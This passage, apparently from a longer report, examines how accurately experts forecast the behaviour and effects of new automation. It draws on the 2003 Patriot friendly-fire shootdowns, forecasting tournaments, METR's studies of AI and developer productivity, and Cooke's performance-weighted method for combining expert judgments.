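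The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker had no ballistic missile to find, but the F/A-18 was nearby, and the interceptor hit it. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He also doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. He argues that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that their commanders had encouraged them to believe the system was more reliable than it was.

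The standby arrangement deserves some of the attention that the director received. It looked like a sensible precaution, but it introduced a new way of operating in the middle of a war, and nobody had much experience with it. In semi-automatic mode, bringing a launcher to ready only prepares it to fire, because an operator still has to authorise the shot, but in automatic mode, with a hostile track already on the screen, it amounts to an order to fire. An experienced officer could therefore give a familiar order and get a result that the order had not produced before.

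After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. An incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement and doesn't rely on the launchers being on standby.

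In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley heard the question from his director, who noticed that Hawley did not seem surprised by the shootdowns.

### Predicting kinds of error but not their number

Hawley concludes from the case that human factors specialists are very good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with a system, but very weak at predicting how many there will be and when. He adds that specialists are better at telling designers how to avoid such errors once a prototype exists than while the system is still being developed.

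The Army could add false tracks to its training exercises, as it did after 2003, or build something like Weapon Safe without knowing how often false tracks occurred, just as a city can plan for stalled robotaxis without knowing how often they will stall. But it would have needed numbers to decide whether to give up automatic mode altogether. Against ballistic missiles, it would have had to weigh the friendly aircraft saved against the missiles that got through, and Hawley's warning was not enough to determine whether the change would be worthwhile.

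Even the war did not provide a good estimate of the system's error rate. Two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. If we treat the engagements as independent trials with a constant error rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 52%. That assumption is doubtful because some units changed their procedures after the first mistake. The right denominator is also unclear. A pilot would want to know the risk per flight near a Patriot battery, which must have been far lower than 18%, while a commander might want the risk per week of operations.

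In 1992 the evidence was even weaker, with some close calls but no losses. If Hawley had predicted a shootdown within five years, he would apparently have been wrong, and the Army might then have felt entitled to ignore him.

The failure at Dhahran fits the same pattern, and the evidence for it does not depend on Hawley's memory. According to *Machine Failing*, technical specialists knew about the timing error and had written a software patch. They did not prioritize the patch because they discounted the possibility that operators would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. They knew how the system could fail but misjudged how often the conditions for that failure would arise.

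### How good was the forecast?

A senior warrant officer who had been a leading technical specialist on the Army's investigation read Hawley's paper after the war and said that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. This is the best testimonial for the paper, but we have it only from Hawley, and the officer already knew what had happened. Readers who know the outcome tend to notice the passages that match it and skip the rest.

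The published paper can't settle the matter, because it is not the text that Hawley wrote in 1992. Hawley and colleagues discuss the 2003 shootdowns and the boards of inquiry, and they cite research from as late as 2004. The paper is also very broad. It lists eight problems that often follow automation:

- benefits that fall short of expectations
- more indicators to monitor
- a false sense of security
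- operators who become monitors instead of active controllers
- loss of familiarity with the system
- errors at a higher level, with larger consequences
- weaker cooperation within crews
- greater training needs

A list this long will fit nearly any accident with an automated system. A generous reader could even credit the paper with foreseeing the failure at Dhahran, since it says that developers often fail to anticipate the problems their systems will create.

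A better test is a report that Hawley completed before the war, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994). It described a plan for a simulator to study how people supervise automated air defence, a project that ended early for lack of money. Hawley warned that poorly designed automation leads operators to lose situation awareness and skills, and that the harm often becomes most apparent during critical events. He also observed that military users tended to train people for automated systems much as they had for older manual ones. The Army's board of inquiry later made the related criticism that Patriot training had emphasised rote drills over judgment.

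Citing another researcher, Hawley warned that operators can easily lose track of which mode an automated system is in, which closely resembles what happened to the F/A-18. He raised this as a drawback of *flexible automation*, a remedy he was exploring in which operators would choose how much of the work to hand to the computer and could change that choice as a battle developed.

He also doubted that semi-automatic mode gave operators a meaningful role, because it kept them involved by making them press keys in response to the machine's decisions. Crews could also lose a meaningful role with Weapon Safe if they consent out of habit.

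However, the report does not mention shooting down friendly aircraft or misclassifying aircraft as missiles, and it gives no rates or dates. It also does not discuss excessive trust in automation, which became central to Hawley's explanation after the war. Part of its warning about poor training is the opposite, that operators would fail to use automated systems to their full potential. Hawley even considered that good computer aids might let less skilled operators perform satisfactorily with much less training, provided that more skilled staff at higher command posts made the harder decisions. In the F/A-18 case, a higher command post gave the ambiguous order.

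The 1994 report supports a narrower claim than the warrant officer's. Nine years before the war, Hawley had described in print how supervisors of an automated air defence system could lose awareness and skill, and lose track of which mode the system was in. The warning about brittle logic and misidentified aircraft came from the earlier studies, which we know through Hawley's later account. Together they cover most of what went wrong in 2003, but we are combining them in hindsight.

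Other evidence supports Hawley's diagnosis more than his foresight, because it dates from after the shootdowns. The Army's board criticised a "blind faith in technology", and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also called for better operator control and more proficient crews, as Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal.

### What a fair count would need

The Patriot case is also subject to selection bias. People remember Hawley's warning because two aircraft were lost. If the war had ended a month earlier, or if the interference had appeared when no aircraft was nearby, the working paper might have gone unnoticed. Other specialists have presumably written equally sensible warnings about systems that later worked well, and nobody has a reason to look for those.

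How accurate expert warnings appear depends heavily on whether a researcher starts from the accidents or from the warnings. Suppose specialists had issued 200 specific warnings about fifty systems, and ten accidents followed, each matching a different warning. A researcher who started from the accidents would find that the specialists had foreseen all ten, while one who started from the warnings would find that 5% had come true. Both figures would be correct, but an organisation might conclude from the first that it should listen to its specialists and from the second that it can't act on everything they say.

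To measure both, a researcher would have to choose the systems without knowing which had accidents. For air defence, the list might include Patriot, the Navy's Aegis and several systems that are rarely written about. The researcher would then collect warnings written before each system was heavily used, including unpublished memos like Hawley's.

Someone also has to decide whether a warning matches an accident, preferably without knowing what happened. Judges could read the 1994 report alongside descriptions of several plausible accidents, some real and some invented, and say which ones it predicts. If they picked the invented accidents as often as the real ones, the report would be too vague to count as a forecast.

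The count would also have to account for how much each system was used. A system that spends ten years in storage has little opportunity to fail in the way experts warned it would. A warning that prevents an accident may also look like a false alarm. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode, in line with the early studies. If this prevented a shootdown in the 1980s, a list of accidents would not show that.

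Wars are a poor source of such data because they are rare and the records tend to start with the disasters. Operational tests should be better, since testers can record every engagement, including the uneventful ones. Hawley reports that some tests between the two wars produced the same kinds of incident as in 2003, and that tests of later Patriot software still did, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced something they had not trained for. He does not say how many tests there were or how many went smoothly.

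## How accurate have expert forecasts of new technology been?

From the mid-1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He collected the forecasts before anyone knew which would come true, so hindsight could not affect which ones he counted. He reported their scores in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

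A typical question was whether something such as a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gives all three answers an equal chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends did clearly better. Experts were barely more accurate in their own speciality than well-informed people from other fields, and their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

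Tetlock found that experts who combine several smaller ideas, whom he called *foxes*, forecast more accurately than *hedgehogs*, who explain most events with one big idea. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own speciality, perhaps because their extra knowledge helped them argue for what they already believed.

Tetlock's later tournaments gave more encouraging results, but over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had several teams compete to forecast world events. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers. After each year, the team named roughly the most accurate 2% *superforecasters*. Most of them stayed well above average the following year, so their scores can't have been mainly luck.

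These volunteers had advantages that an adviser on new automation lacks. Most questions closed within a year, forecasters could change their estimates as news arrived, and they repeatedly learned how accurate they had been. The tournaments are good evidence that some people can judge events a few months ahead under those conditions, but weak evidence that the same people could tell how a control room will work in five years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge a similar limit in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, where they argue that tournaments are poorly suited to risks with extreme stakes, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

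### Audits of old technology forecasts

Politics may be unusually hard to forecast, so technology forecasts are a closer comparison. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues compared the dates predicted in published forecasts with the dates the events happened, if they did.

Quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend line, produced the most accurate dates, but methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts whose events occurred. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Hawley made a similar distinction after the Patriot shootdowns. The audit covered the arrival of new technologies rather than their failures, but finding the same distinction in such different evidence is useful.

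Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, and that long-range forecasts were less accurate than short-range ones.

For *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti had expert assessors compare 1990s forecasts of the military technology of 2020 with what the open literature showed. The assessors judged the forecasts to be quite accurate overall, although accuracy differed sharply between technologies for handling information and those for producing physical effects.

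Audits like these are less rigorous than forecasting tournaments because most old forecasts have no probabilities attached and auditors have to interpret vague wording. If someone predicted in 1995 that robotic vehicles would be in wide use by 2020, the auditor, who already knows what happened, has to decide what counts as a robotic vehicle and how many would count as wide use.

Studies of past forecasts also mostly test whether experts foresaw that a technology would arrive, rather than how it would fail. Someone in 1975 who predicted that the US Army would field an air defence system able to fire without a person's approval would have been right, but would not necessarily have foreseen that one such system, Patriot, would shoot down an RAF Tornado by mistake in 2003.

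### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A more recent tournament avoids most of the problems with wording, because the organisers wrote the questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran it between June and October 2022 with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who are accurate about the near future hold particular views about the distant future.

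By mid-2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports, 38 near-term questions had known answers, out of 172 in total. Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

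| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no events, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The four results are hardly independent, though, because language models improved faster than people expected, and this raised every result in the table. It may be fairer to count one bad forecast for each group instead of four.

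Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, about 60 times the actual amount.

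In all six of these cases, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. People who work on a technology may tend to expect more of it. If so, an organisation can't tell from their enthusiasm whether a particular forecast is right.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Either kind of expertise was better than none, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

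Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

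Tetlock's political experts had also been less accurate than trend extrapolation, about two decades earlier. That method is hard to apply to a new automation regime because it needs a series of past observations. A company that has never run remote assistance, for example, has no trend in requests per mile to extend. The best it can do is use trends for parts of the system, such as how often its software hesitates in tests, and ask experts what will be different once the parts work together.

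The tournament also gives little help in choosing whom to believe about disasters. The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Short-run questions can still reveal who is careless or overconfident, which is why some expert panels weight members by their scores. But a good record on these questions does not seem to identify the people with sound views on rare catastrophes. This may change when the next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

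### Which trend to extend

Forecasts made since 2022 suggest that extending a trend takes more judgment than it seems to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey about AI progress during 2025 was close to the actual result on four technical tests. On a fifth test, which measured cybersecurity skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents who explained their answers for that test had apparently ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the test looked hard.

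Longer forecasts from the same period have done worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. Benjamin Todd, a panel member, compares some of these forecasts with events so far in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that most members expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd himself had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. His forecast was higher than most, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

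Panel members got some things right. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. One member, not the institute, made this tally, so the choice of questions may have affected the result.

Todd attributes the misses to two mistakes in reading trends. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also paid too little attention to proportional growth. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has gained two points, but it has also doubled. Four more gains of two points would bring it to 12%, while four more doublings would bring it to 64%.

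The largest error in Todd's collection comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Some forecasters have expected too much of AI over the same period. In early 2025, a group of researchers published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In the scenario, the best score on a common coding test reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the scenario's figure.

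An organisation could now ask an AI system for the forecast. ForecastBench is an ongoing contest in which people and AI systems answer the same kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. Many of the questions come from published time series, where an AI system can quickly look up past rates, and the rest come from prediction markets. For automation that no one has yet operated, an AI system would have no past rates to look up either.

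### A trial in which every group guessed wrong

Tournament forecasters judge events from a distance. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well people judge a new tool in work they know intimately. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked for an average of five years on large projects with high standards for new code.

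Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded their own times. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of early 2025.

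The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result. These were 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, by the count in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). They received detailed information about the study and could earn up to $50 for an accurate guess. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average answers and the result come to:

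- economists' forecast: 61 minutes with AI
- machine learning experts' forecast: 62 minutes
- developers' forecast: 76 minutes
- developers' estimate after the study: 80 minutes
- measured: 119 minutes

The developers were 19% slower with AI, though they thought it had made them 20% faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would contradict all four estimates. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence for five. Several of these were specific to the setting, and the researchers said that AI might well help in other work, or in the same work once the tools improved.

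The people who knew the work best made the least inaccurate forecast, but they still got the direction wrong. After doing the tasks, they moved their estimate only four points closer to the correct figure.

### Has the slowdown lasted?

AI almost certainly no longer slows developers down, although researchers have found it surprisingly hard to measure how much AI now helps. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but in February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust its results.

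The new experiment had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change in time.

Both figures are probably too low because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. By early 2026, more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, and the researchers had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer told METR (2026) that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Excluding such tasks hides much of the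 benefit being measured. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and others ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how many hours a task had taken.

METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the experiment provided only very weak evidence of how much faster.

Survey estimates are larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median answer for the value of what they produced was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that have become quick but were never very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

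The same workers estimated in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The two results could both be right, because the survey covered different people and used a different measure, but they are hard to reconcile. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew about the trial. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more. The researchers could inspect public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

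The latest measurement gave AI to every participant, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from the end of November, participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

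METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of that acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the tests. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes.

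The slowdown found in 2025 applies to particular tools used by particular developers, so it isn't a measure of AI's effect on programming today. The developers' beliefs about the slowdown are more likely to carry over to other systems.

### Using a system without measuring its effect

A few months with a new system may not correct people's mistaken beliefs about it, although people usually assume it will. In the first METR trial, expert developers each did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and wrote down their times. These conditions were close to ideal for correcting a mistake, but the developers finished with nearly the same mistaken belief they had started with.

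The developers could not see how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it. Each did perhaps eight tasks with AI and eight without, some taking minutes and others hours, so a 19% difference could easily have been lost in the variation. The researchers could detect it only because they pooled all 16 developers' tasks, assigned AI at random and adjusted for how hard each task was. Similarly, safety drivers who take over whenever a car hesitates never see what it would have done without them.

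Users sometimes underestimate how much a tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* also describes an earlier trial in which freelance programmers used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for one short, standard task. They were 56% faster with it but guessed about 35%. An organisation therefore can't correct its users' estimates by subtracting a fixed amount for enthusiasm.

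Other research on AI coding tools shows some of the same gap between perceived and measured productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found that reported effects were often positive, but more so in studies of perceived productivity than in studies that measured it objectively. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that experiments that randomly gave AI to developers in their ordinary jobs have found results ranging from no significant change in finished work to a clear increase.

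Safety is probably harder than speed to judge from use. A developer experiences the time every task takes, but an operator may work for years without seeing an accident that a new system has made more likely. Patriot crews' extensive experience of automatic mode after 1991 seems to have raised their confidence more than it improved their judgment. When experienced users say a new arrangement feels safer, the organisation learns how it feels to use, but should measure separately how often things go wrong.

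An organisation should also compare the old and new ways of working early, because it may not be able to once it has closed its old control room. METR's second experiment ran into trouble because the developers had become attached to the new way of working and would no longer accept the old one for half of their tasks.

### From capability to safe operation

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated new technology, sometimes in the same field and at nearly the same time. In 2022, AI specialists gave low odds to test scores that AI reached within three years. In 2025, machine learning experts greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up skilled developers' work.

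The two errors are compatible because a test leaves out much of the work. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by AI agents that passed the automatic checks in a popular coding test. Better models have not closed this gap between test results and real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capability.

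Forecasts of safe operation are harder still because they concern how often the technology fails. Suppose an expert predicts that a driverless car will handle 98% of difficult junctions without help, and it handles 99%. The forecast of capability is off by only one percentage point, but the car needs help at one junction in a hundred instead of two. A company that hired remote staff based on the forecast would have twice as many as it needed. If the car handled 96%, the forecast would be off by only two points, and the company would have half the staff it needed.

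Neither number indicates how serious a failure would be, whether failures would happen together, or how a tired person would respond to the third one in a minute. These depend on the whole automation regime, but a capability forecast covers only the machine.

Capability forecasts matter for deciding when to prepare. If experts expect a machine to need constant supervision for another ten years but it can work alone in two, managers may remove the supervisors before anyone has studied what they were doing. If experts expect the improvement too soon, the organisation may stop training people it will still need. Past forecasts give no good reason to plan for only one of these errors.

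## Can testing experts on known answers show whom to trust?

An organisation planning new automation can't yet check its advisers' predictions about the system, but it can test them on questions whose answers it already knows. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known way of doing this in the 1980s. His *classical model* is a form of *structured expert judgment*, which treats experts' estimates as testable data. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, ice sheets and civil aviation.

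Each expert answers the questions of interest, which the organisation needs answered, and *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

Suppose a city wants to know how many requests for help a fleet of driverless taxis would send during a power cut. A seed question might be how many calls the city's bus control room took in the hour after the last big power cut. An expert who answers 40, 90 and 200 is 90% sure that the number was between 40 and 200.

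### Scoring ten answers

The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's percentages are right, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how to measure the departure from this pattern. With N seed questions, s the observed share of true answers in an interval and p the expected share, the statistic is:

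2N × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four intervals

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The statistic is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones, and it grows as they diverge. The *calibration score* is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as the statistic. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse by luck. A higher score is better, unlike with the Brier score.

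Two invented experts answer ten seed questions:

| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

- Expert A: 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.5 ln 1.11) ≈ 1.5
- Expert B: 20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.1 ln 0.22 + 0.2 ln 0.44 + 0.3 ln 6) ≈ 21.1

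Expert B's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten answers but contained only three, so B is badly overconfident.

Experts could do well on calibration alone by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an *information score*. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest value any expert gave, stretches it if necessary to include the true answer, and adds 10% at each end. The score is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the expert's four intervals, where p is the probability of an interval and r is the fraction of the span it covers. It is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly and rises as the expert concentrates it. On a span from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

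Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If A's information score is 0.55 and B's is 1.14, the products are about 0.37 and 0.0001, so A gets more than 99.9% of the weight even though B's ranges are half as wide. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for the questions of interest. Many analysts also drop everyone below a calibration cut-off, chosen to give the combination the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves one or two experts with all the weight.

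Poor scores are common, even among people chosen for their expertise and asked about their own field. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed 45 studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

### What ten questions can miss

Ten questions are enough to expose an expert like B, but not to rank good experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers differed only in four middle values. The expert whose four values were exactly right scored lower, 0.39 against 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the middle value. They advise against drawing conclusions from such differences, and suggest at least 15 seed questions instead of the eight to ten that Cooke originally recommended.

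The calibration score also penalizes overly wide ranges only lightly. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, with five above and five below the expert's middle values, scores 0.55. Ten questions are too few to tell whether that expert is well calibrated or gives ranges three times too wide.

Related seed questions cause a different error. If all ten concern calls to control rooms in the same unusually stormy winter, an expert who did not expect the storms may guess too low on most of them. The formula treats these as separate mistakes, although they all come from not expecting the storms. In Calleo's simulations, the score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies whose questions covered the same quantities in several regions and periods, 18 to 21 seed questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent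 ones. That estimate depended on how Calleo modelled the relationship between the questions.

Some of the 75% may therefore be better than their scores. If related questions halved the effective number of seed questions in every study, the share below 0.05 would fall to 53%, which would still leave many experts overconfident.

### Does weighting improve the forecast?

An organisation could skip the scores and give every expert equal weight. To test whether the scores help, a researcher would ideally compare the score-weighted and equally weighted combinations with the true answers to the questions of interest. Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that this is rarely possible, because people use expert judgment when they can't observe the answer.

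Early comparisons therefore tested performance weights on the seed questions themselves. The weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives reason to discount this result, because the researchers had set the weights using the same questions and the same formula that they used to judge success.

Colson and Cooke dealt with the first problem by holding some questions back. With ten seed questions, for example, they calculated weights from each of the 45 possible sets of eight, scored the weighted forecast on the other two questions, and averaged the results. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two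 methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 of the 49 would be less than one in five million.

The weighted forecasts won because their ranges were narrower. Their calibration was worse, with an average score of 0.43 on the questions held back, against 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss for much more informative forecasts, which is reasonable for many scientific questions. But a city deciding how many remote operators to have on duty in a power cut mostly needs the top of the range to be high enough, and may prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

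Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. Averaging the experts' middle values gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions. Performance weighting reduced the remaining error by about an eighth.

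Other researchers have had less favourable results. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found that performance weights had a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, so the combination gives that tail only a 32% chance. If the analyst leaves out a head instead, that head also gets only 32%. Holding back two questions of ten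 presumably leaves some of this bias, so Colson and Cooke's result may understate the benefit of performance weights.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt that unequal weights will bring significant benefits, because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to build. They consider ten seed questions too few. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, as reported in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). Cooke (2015), in a reply in the same journal, complained that they had ignored the public data on how experts perform. They answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

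Cooke's group later tested whether experts differ in skill or just have good and bad days. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, so that each shuffled "expert" had a random mix of the panel's answers. If the differences between experts were noise, two or three of the 49 real panels would be expected to have an average calibration score above 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences might be noise in about a fifth of the panels.

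This is a good answer to the claim that seed questions can't distinguish between experts, but it doesn't address Bolger and Rowe's doubt about validity, because the shuffled answers were all to seed questions. Cooke and colleagues warn that their results might not extend to the questions of interest if something peculiar to the seed questions caused the differences.

Even where skill carries over to new questions, there is little reason to give the top scorer all the weight. Calleo simulated panels whose members kept the same strengths and faults on new questions. Weighting every expert in proportion to their score made the forecast's error measure 13% to 19% lower than weighting them equally. The usual cut-off, which put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, brought little or no gain over equal weights.

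### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Other structured procedures change what experts learn from one another before the organisers combine their answers.

In a *Delphi* exercise, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior controller to disagree with a chief engineer. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical application of Cooke's model, criticises Delphi for forcing agreement. But organisers can stop while the experts still disagree, and can report the spread of answers.

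In *SHELF*, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts make private estimates and then meet to discuss them. A facilitator helps them agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might accept after hearing the discussion. The group combines the estimates by judgment instead of with a formula, and the result depends a good deal on the facilitator.

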